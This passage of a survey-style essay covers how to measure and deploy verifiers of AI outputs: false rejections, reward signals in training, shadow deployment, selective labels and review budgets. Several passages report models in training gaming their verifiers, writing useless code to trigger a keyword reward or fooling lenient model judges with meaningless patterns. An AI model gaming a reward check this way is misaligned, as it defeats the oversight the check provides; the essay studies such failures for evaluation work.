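| Correct solutions rejected | 26 of 69 (38%) | 6 of 27 (22%) |

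A test that checks only whether verdicts match labels would give GPT-4o-mini a detection rate of 58% on GPQA. Most of those detections came with a mistaken objection, which counted as a success only because the solution contained some other error. The same kind of objection to a correct solution is a false rejection. If nearly all the solutions are sound, few contain a real error that could make a mistaken objection look right.

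A verifier can also do harm when it correctly rejects work but gives the wrong reason. A solver that acts on the objection may change a correct step and leave the real error in place, and a system that stores reviews as lessons may preserve the verifier's mistake.

Stricter instructions made only a small difference. When Liu and colleagues told the model to reject anything without positive support, it rejected 13 more wrong GPQA solutions and named the error in five more than before. It also rejected four additional correct solutions.

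### Training on false rejections

False rejections in training can teach a model to avoid correct reasoning. Many reinforcement-learning methods have a model attempt each problem several times and compare the rewards within the group. In a widely used version called GRPO, attempt i gets the learning signal

(reward of attempt i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, but the verifier rejects two of them because they use an unusual method. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two accepted solutions get a signal of about +1.7, and the other six get about −0.6. Training therefore makes the unusual method less likely, just as it does the wrong answers. With a perfect verifier, the two rejected solutions would have received +1.

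If the verifier rejects all eight attempts, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In the batch that Yin and colleagues analysed, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers rejected everything, so a model would learn nothing from those tasks either.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic using a verifier with deliberately introduced errors. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models learned to avoid the format and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect verifier. False acceptances could do permanent damage. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write useless code with an arbitrary answer, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

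Natural false rejections may be harder for a model to avoid. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based answer checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and that this rate rose with stronger models and more varied questions. They trained one model with a rule-based checker and another with a hybrid, which asked a language model to review whatever the rules rejected. The best version trained with the rules averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the hybrid, and further training did not close the gap.

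Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. Repairing the false rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46. These losses lasted, while those in the arithmetic experiment mostly did not. This is probably because a model can easily change its format but can't avoid hard problems or answers that the checker's rules don't cover.

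However, more lenient verifiers can make training worse. Huang and colleagues found that some language-model verifiers judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than rules did, but that models in training learned to fool them with meaningless patterns.

### Capping false rejections and confirming errors

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, present OSVerify, a system for problems where most proposed solutions are wrong and a valid one is too valuable to lose. It aims for the highest detection rate D that keeps the false-rejection rate F at or below a chosen limit. Experts then review whatever it accepts. If a share p of the solutions is flawed, the average number of reviews for each valid solution that reaches the experts is

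1 + p × (1 − D) / ((1 − p) × (1 − F))

When only 1% of solutions are valid and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of those, the share of flawed solutions it catches strongly affects how much reviewing is left. If it rejects 38.4% of flawed solutions, reviewers must check an average of about 65 accepted solutions for each valid one they find. If it rejects 70.4%, they must check about 32.

OSVerify separates looking for errors from confirming them:

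1. It splits the solution in two, then splits the parts again where useful.
2. A language model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full text available.
3. A second step checks each proposed error and classes it as unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this check, usually 16 times.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one proposed error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if its score reaches a threshold.

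Nie and colleagues compared this with asking the same model to judge the whole solution 16 times. The table gives detection rates for the open model gpt-oss-120b with false rejections limited to 5%:

| Benchmark | Repeated judgment | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained error checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition-level problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
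| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Training the error checker helped most when Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections. Under that limit, the trained checker rejected 85.8% of invalid solutions on Putnam100, while the untrained one could not reject any.

These results come from thresholds chosen on the same solutions used to measure performance, so the 5% limit on rejecting valid solutions might not hold on new problems. By the rule of three, confirming the limit would take about 60 new valid solutions with no rejections. That many will be hard to collect where valid solutions are rare.

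Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with more capable models to review 11 mathematical preprints by OpenAI, each of which claimed to solve a major problem. OSVerify found errors in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed that the errors were real. The main conclusions still held after the errors were corrected. This is good evidence that OSVerify can find natural errors in advanced work, but Nie and colleagues do not report how many of its other objections were mistaken. A system that automatically rejected any manuscript with a confirmed error might have discarded 11 papers that needed only repairs.

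DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model that DeepSeek released in 2025, uses a similar check during training. Its verifier is trained to list the problems in a proof and score the proof. If the reward depended only on the score, the verifier could report nonexistent problems in a flawed proof and still receive the full reward. The reward therefore also depends on a second check of whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. This check targets the fault that Liu and colleagues measured in GPT-4o-mini.

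Confirmation helps only if the confirming model checks the objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model criticised proposed answers to coding and logic problems before a weaker one judged them. In three of five pairings, this cut the judge's false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in false rejections. Criticism brought no measurable benefit in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

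Where flaws are rare, most of OSVerify's rejections would be wrong unless its limit on false rejections were much stricter than 5%.

### When a high false-rejection rate is acceptable

If accepting a flaw would be very harmful, discarding some sound work may be worthwhile. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances in training teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. However, in methods that compare attempts within a group, withholding a reward can produce a negative signal. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues still support the general claim that false acceptances do more harm, since only false acceptances caused their models to collapse.

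The choice between a strict verifier and a lenient one depends on how common flaws are and how much each mistake costs. The strict one has the lower expected cost if

p × (extra flaws caught) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (extra false rejections) × (cost of a false rejection)

where the extra flaws caught and extra false rejections are the differences between the two verifiers' rates. Suppose the strict verifier catches 99% of flaws and rejects 40% of sound work, while the lenient one catches 90% and rejects 5%. If half the cases are flawed, the strict verifier is better when a miss costs more than about four times as much as a false rejection. If only 1% are flawed, a miss would have to cost about 385 times as much.

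Perhaps 99% of claimed solutions to open problems might be flawed. A strict verifier would then be better unless losing a valid solution is more than about 25 times as bad as accepting a flawed one. Some people would say it is, which is why Nie and colleagues set a limit on false rejections.

This calculation requires the false-rejection rate. An operator who knows that a verifier rejects 40% of sound work can plan for the loss, for example by sending rejected work to another reviewer. Without the rate, the operator can't distinguish a strict verifier from a broken one that rejects everything. In most fields, testers can measure the rate on sound examples before they let the verifier reject anything.

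## Postponing validation until real flaws appear

When natural flaws are too scarce to measure a verifier's miss rate, the tester can use deferred validation, which means running the verifier on ordinary work, without letting it reject anything, until enough flaws have turned up.

### The procedure

1. Fix the version of the verifier, including its model, prompt, tools and threshold.
2. Record its verdict on every case, with the date and the full text it read.
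3. Let no verdict block, delay or alter any work, and hide the verdicts from the people who write and use it.
4. Have experts review the rejections and a random sample of the acceptances, without telling them which are which.
5. Decide before the first verdict what evidence would give the verifier the power to reject, and when to stop if that evidence hasn't arrived.

If an expert finds a real flaw, someone can correct it straight away, because the tester already has the label.

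### Silent trials and shadow deployment

In a silent trial, a hospital research team records a model's predictions for real patients without showing them to the treating clinicians. In software, this is usually called shadow deployment. A new system runs on live inputs, but its output has no effect. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a version of this in Britain's National Health Service. Hiding the output from radiologists removed the risk that they would defer to it.

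*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a held-out fifth of the original data, the model flagged 92% of the obstructed kidneys and 31% of the others. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys in 150 patients. Clinicians decided on surgery without seeing the predictions, and their decisions were later used as the labels.

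The model flagged every kidney. Kwong and colleagues first suspected differences in the new patients, who were younger on average, but adjusting for age made almost no difference. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the model flagged 98% of the obstructed kidneys and 68% of the others. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which it flagged 97% of the obstructed kidneys and 46% of the others. The team needed the second trial because it had used the first one to find the fix.

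A proof verifier could fail in a similar way if it were tested on clean text but used on text from scanned pages. In a silent trial, a model that flags everything does no harm.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye (2026)* reports a smaller discovery of the same kind, in a checker for a language-model agent's output. On the checker's first run in shadow mode, a rule against repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. The false alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. This suggests that the fix worked, but there may also have been no flaws to catch. The evidence about detection comes from six offline tests. The checker passed all six, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%.

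Many silent trials provide little evidence about errors because nobody checks the outputs thoroughly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials among 891 articles from 2015 to 2025. Most reported statistics such as precision and recall, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the clinical facts. In software, *Persona Guardrail (2026)* warns that disagreements between the new system's verdicts and the current system's identify cases to investigate but are not error rates, since the current system may be the one that is wrong.

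### Why rejected work stops producing evidence

Suppose a verifier reads 1,000 proofs, of which 50 are flawed, and rejects 60. If the operator discards those 60, nobody builds on them or finds out whether they were flawed. Suppose that people eventually find 20 flawed proofs among the 940 accepted. As far as the operator can tell, the verifier's detection rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 60 rejections were mistaken, to 60/80, or 75%, if all of them were right. If the operator had only recorded the verdicts, all 1,000 proofs would have stayed in use. Later experience might then have revealed that 30 of the rejections were right, which would give a detection rate of 30/50, or 60%, and a false-rejection rate of 30/950, or about 3%.

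*The Selective Labels Problem (2017)* describes this difficulty using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. The paper gets around this by exploiting the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve.

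Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. They call attempts to fill in these missing outcomes "reject inference". Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that testing a credit-scoring model only on accepted applicants makes it look too good, because an earlier model rated those applicants as the least risky. They could instead test on a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that inferring the missing outcomes did little to improve the models, and that correcting the evaluation was much more promising.

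One correction gives extra weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency (2018)* explains that this can't work for a type of case that always gets rejected, because no such case has a known outcome. If a verifier rejects every proof in an unusual notation, there are no accepted proofs in that notation to reweight. Unrecorded information is another problem. When decision-makers know things that aren't in the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels (2026)* can only partly determine how well an algorithm would do.

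If the operator of a verifier keeps a rejected proof, an expert can still read it and look for flaws. Lenders don't have this advantage, because they can't find out what would have happened to a loan they never made. The operator loses it too when a flaw becomes apparent only in use, such as a flaw in an algorithm's design that appears only after someone runs it.

### How long the wait lasts

Suppose the operator will let the verifier reject work once its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. A verifier that misses 5% of flaws has a 5.1% chance of catching 58 in a row (0.95^58) and a 4.8% chance of catching 59. So the operator needs the verifier to catch 59 natural flaws without a miss. The rule of three gives a similar number, 60.

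If 0.5% of cases are flawed and experts review 200 random cases a week, they will find an average of one flaw a week. The wait is then about 59 weeks, though it could easily be as short as 47 or as long as 72, because flaws don't arrive at regular intervals. The wait depends heavily on the prevalence:

| Prevalence of flaws | Weeks to find 59 flaws | Weeks to find 93 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 9 |
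| 1% | 30 | 47 |
| 0.5% | 59 | 93 |
| 0.1% | 295 | 465 |

The last column is for a looser rule that lets the verifier miss at most one flaw in 93. It provides the same confidence and fails fewer good verifiers. A verifier with a true miss rate of 1% has a 55% chance of catching 59 flaws in a row, but a 76% chance of missing at most one in 93.

The operator has to choose between these rules in advance. If an operator plans to stop at 59 flaws but continues to 93 after seeing one miss, a verifier that misses 5% of flaws would pass 7.5% of the time, because it has two chances to pass.

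Reviewing the rejections as well doesn't shorten the wait, because the verifier has already caught every flaw among them, but it does show what share of the rejections are right. If the experts notice only 60% of flaws, the wait to find 59 grows to about 98 weeks, and the flaws they overlook may be the ones the verifier also misses.

### When the system changes during the wait

Few developers will leave a system unchanged for more than a year. If they replace the verifier, the old version's verdicts are no longer evidence about the new one, but the tester can run the new version on the flawed cases already found without paying for more expert time. Only flaws from the random sample are suitable, because those that experts found by reading the old version's rejections would favour any new version that catches the same things. The developers must also not have used these flaws to improve the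 new version.

A change of generator is harder to deal with because the new one may make different mistakes. If developers replace the generator every 26 weeks and experts find one flaw a week, each generator yields about 26 flaws. Even if the verifier caught all of them, its miss rate on that generator's flaws could still be 11%. The tester can pool flaws from several generators, but the result is then an average over generators that are mostly no longer in use.

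Better generators also make flaws rarer, and halving the prevalence doubles the wait. Prevalence can differ from what was planned even without a new generator. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that ran silently in a hospital in May and June 2020. Of 375 examinations, 10.1% preceded a deterioration within four days, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. A tester who had planned around the earlier figure would have waited twice as long as expected.

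### An audit of 177 real outputs

Where flawed outputs are common, testers can sample existing outputs instead of waiting for flaws to appear. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained language models to disprove false mathematical claims. They made each claim by removing one assumption from a textbook theorem, and kept 4,707 claims. For each one, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a verifier, a short Python program that checks whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the remaining assumptions and violates the conclusion.

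Zouak and colleagues first wrote a suite of tests for these verifiers by hand but abandoned it. The verifiers use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the cases that arise, so judging their code was slow and largely subjective. Instead, they sampled 177 counterexamples that their models had proposed, and one of them judged whether each was valid. The verifiers had accepted 101, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid, so they were right in 97.7% of cases.

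The paper gives a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, the share of acceptances that were wrong. The miss rate is the share of invalid counterexamples that the verifiers accept, and it depends on their overall acceptance rate. If the sample had the same mix of verdicts as the full set of outputs, the miss rate would be 2/76, or 2.6%, and the false-rejection rate 2/101, or 2.0%. If the verifiers accepted only 30% of all outputs, the same audit would imply a miss rate of about 0.9% and a false-rejection rate of about 5.9%.

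The audit also covers only 177 cases and relies on a single annotator, and Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that both limit what they can conclude. Based on the exact one-sided bounds, up to 6% of acceptances and 8% of rejections could be wrong.

They found no sign that the models had learned to exploit the verifiers. But the counterexamples came from held-out claims, whose verifiers had not supplied rewards in training. A model that had learned to exploit a bug in one training verifier might have no opportunity to do so there. A better test would be to audit the outputs that the models produced on the training claims at the end of training.

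Zouak and colleagues argue that the programs need only one audit because they never change, whereas a judge can make different mistakes each time it runs. The programs do stay the same, but a better model may propose counterexamples that expose shortcuts that used to be harmless.

### Flaws that come to light later

Some labels become available without anyone paying for a review, because authors correct or retract papers, other researchers fail to replicate a result, or someone writes a formal proof. A verdict that the verifier recorded years earlier can then be checked against the new label.

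Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used such evidence to build SPOT, a benchmark of errors in published papers and preprints. They started with 14,000 withdrawn preprints and with comments from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in papers. They filtered automatically for comments that identified a specific location, which left about 27,000 items. They then removed errors that a reader could not detect from the paper alone and kept only recent papers, which left 273. After they checked that the authors had acknowledged each error, 83 papers with 91 errors remained. Of these errors, 59 had led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Thirty-seven are mistakes in equations or proofs, and many of the others are duplicated images or inconsistent data.

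The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false. They thought it very unlikely that many were genuine, but nobody had checked them all.

Newer systems do much better on part of the benchmark. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these errors in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. These figures aren't comparable with o3's, because the subset excludes duplicated images and the grading was less strict about wording. PAT missed only three of the 29 errors,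 but the sample is so small that its true miss rate on errors like these could still be 25%.

Jayaram and colleagues suggest that one model call per new preprint would have caught more than half of these errors before submission. But they report only the share of errors found, not the number of false alarms. SPOT can't be used to measure how often a verifier would object to a sound paper either, because every paper in it contains a known error.

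Retrospective tests also call for caution because the retractions are public. A newer model may have seen them in training, and PAT can search the web. In at least one case PAT clearly did the mathematics, because it constructed a counterexample to a false claim about Banach spaces. Recording the verdict before the retraction would remove any doubt about whether the verifier relied on it.

The flaws that eventually appear are also a biased sample. Papers that nobody reads closely rarely get corrected, and SPOT excludes any error that a paper's authors dispute. A lack of corrections is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound. Errors can persist for a long time even in test problems written by experts. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that a substantial fraction of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, later turned out to have errors.

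The label may not concern the reasoning. A failed replication can result from chance or bad data. A formal proof shows that a theorem is true, but the original argument for it may still be flawed, like the student's odd-number proof.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a week, 0.5% of them flawed, and the verifier would catch 90% of flawed cases and wrongly reject 1% of sound ones. If the operator waits 59 weeks to use the verifier, about 2,650 flawed cases it would have stopped go through, minus the few that reviewers catch. Waiting also avoids wrongly rejecting about 5,870 sound cases. It is therefore better to wait if letting a flawed case through is less than about 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The operator is waiting because the verifier's detection rate is unknown, but can calculate the trade-off for a range of possible rates.

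The random reviews also take about three years of an expert's working time. An operator who can't spare that much time may cut the weekly sample, which makes the wait longer.

Postponement can also become permanent. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the test takes almost six years, and by then the developers will probably have replaced everything being tested. The delay may go unnoticed, because a verifier that never acts causes no complaints. The plan therefore needs an end date, at which the operator can abandon the verifier, pay for more reviews, or give the verifier a power that requires less evidence.

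### Powers short of rejection

| Power | What happens to a flagged case | Main cost of a mistaken flag |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Nothing | None |
| Advise the author | The author decides whether to change it | The author's time |
| Refer to a person | A reviewer decides whether it is flawed | The reviewer's time |
| Hold | It waits until someone approves it | Delay |
| Reject with appeal | It is lost unless the author objects | Sound work by authors who don't appeal |
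| Reject outright | It is lost | Sound work |

In the example with 10,000 cases a week, the verifier would flag about 145, and a reviewer who read only those would find 45 flaws, compared with one in 200 random reviews. If the detection rate were 20% instead of 90%, the verifier would flag about 110 cases, of which 10 would be flawed, which is still far better than random review. Referring flagged cases to a person can therefore be worthwhile long before anyone knows the miss rate, and a few weeks of reviews would show what share of the flags are right.

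A person can also choose a response that suits the flaw. For instance, the errors OSVerify found in 11 preprints were real, but the papers needed repairs rather than rejection.

Jayaram and colleagues describe a similar range of roles for AI in peer review, from a tool for authors to fully automatic decisions. They tried PAT as a tool for authors at two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, where it reviewed more than 4,700 papers before submission and only the authors saw its reports. Over 90% of the authors who answered a survey found the reports very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can ignore a mistaken objection with little harm, so the reports were useful as advice, but they would have been a poor basis for rejecting papers automatically.

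Even if a verifier only advises authors, they may fix flaws it catches, which makes its detection rate look lower on the finished papers. Suppose 100 drafts each contain one flaw, the verifier catches 80 of the flaws, and the authors fix 70 of those 80. If the tester runs the verifier on the finished papers, it will catch only 10 of the remaining 30 flaws, and its detection rate will appear to be 33% instead of 80%. The tester should therefore use the verdicts on the first drafts.

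Sending people only the flagged cases brings back verification bias, so experts still need to review a random sample of the accepted cases. Reviewers may also start to agree with the flags out of habit. The operator can check for this by giving some flagged cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know they were flagged.

If the verifier is eventually allowed to reject cases, the operator should keep everything it rejects and send a random sample to experts, much as the lender approved some loans at random. At 145 rejections a week, reviewing one in ten would provide about 750 labels a year. The operator can use these labels to estimate the share of rejections that are correct, and can return the verifier to referring cases if that share falls below a preset level.
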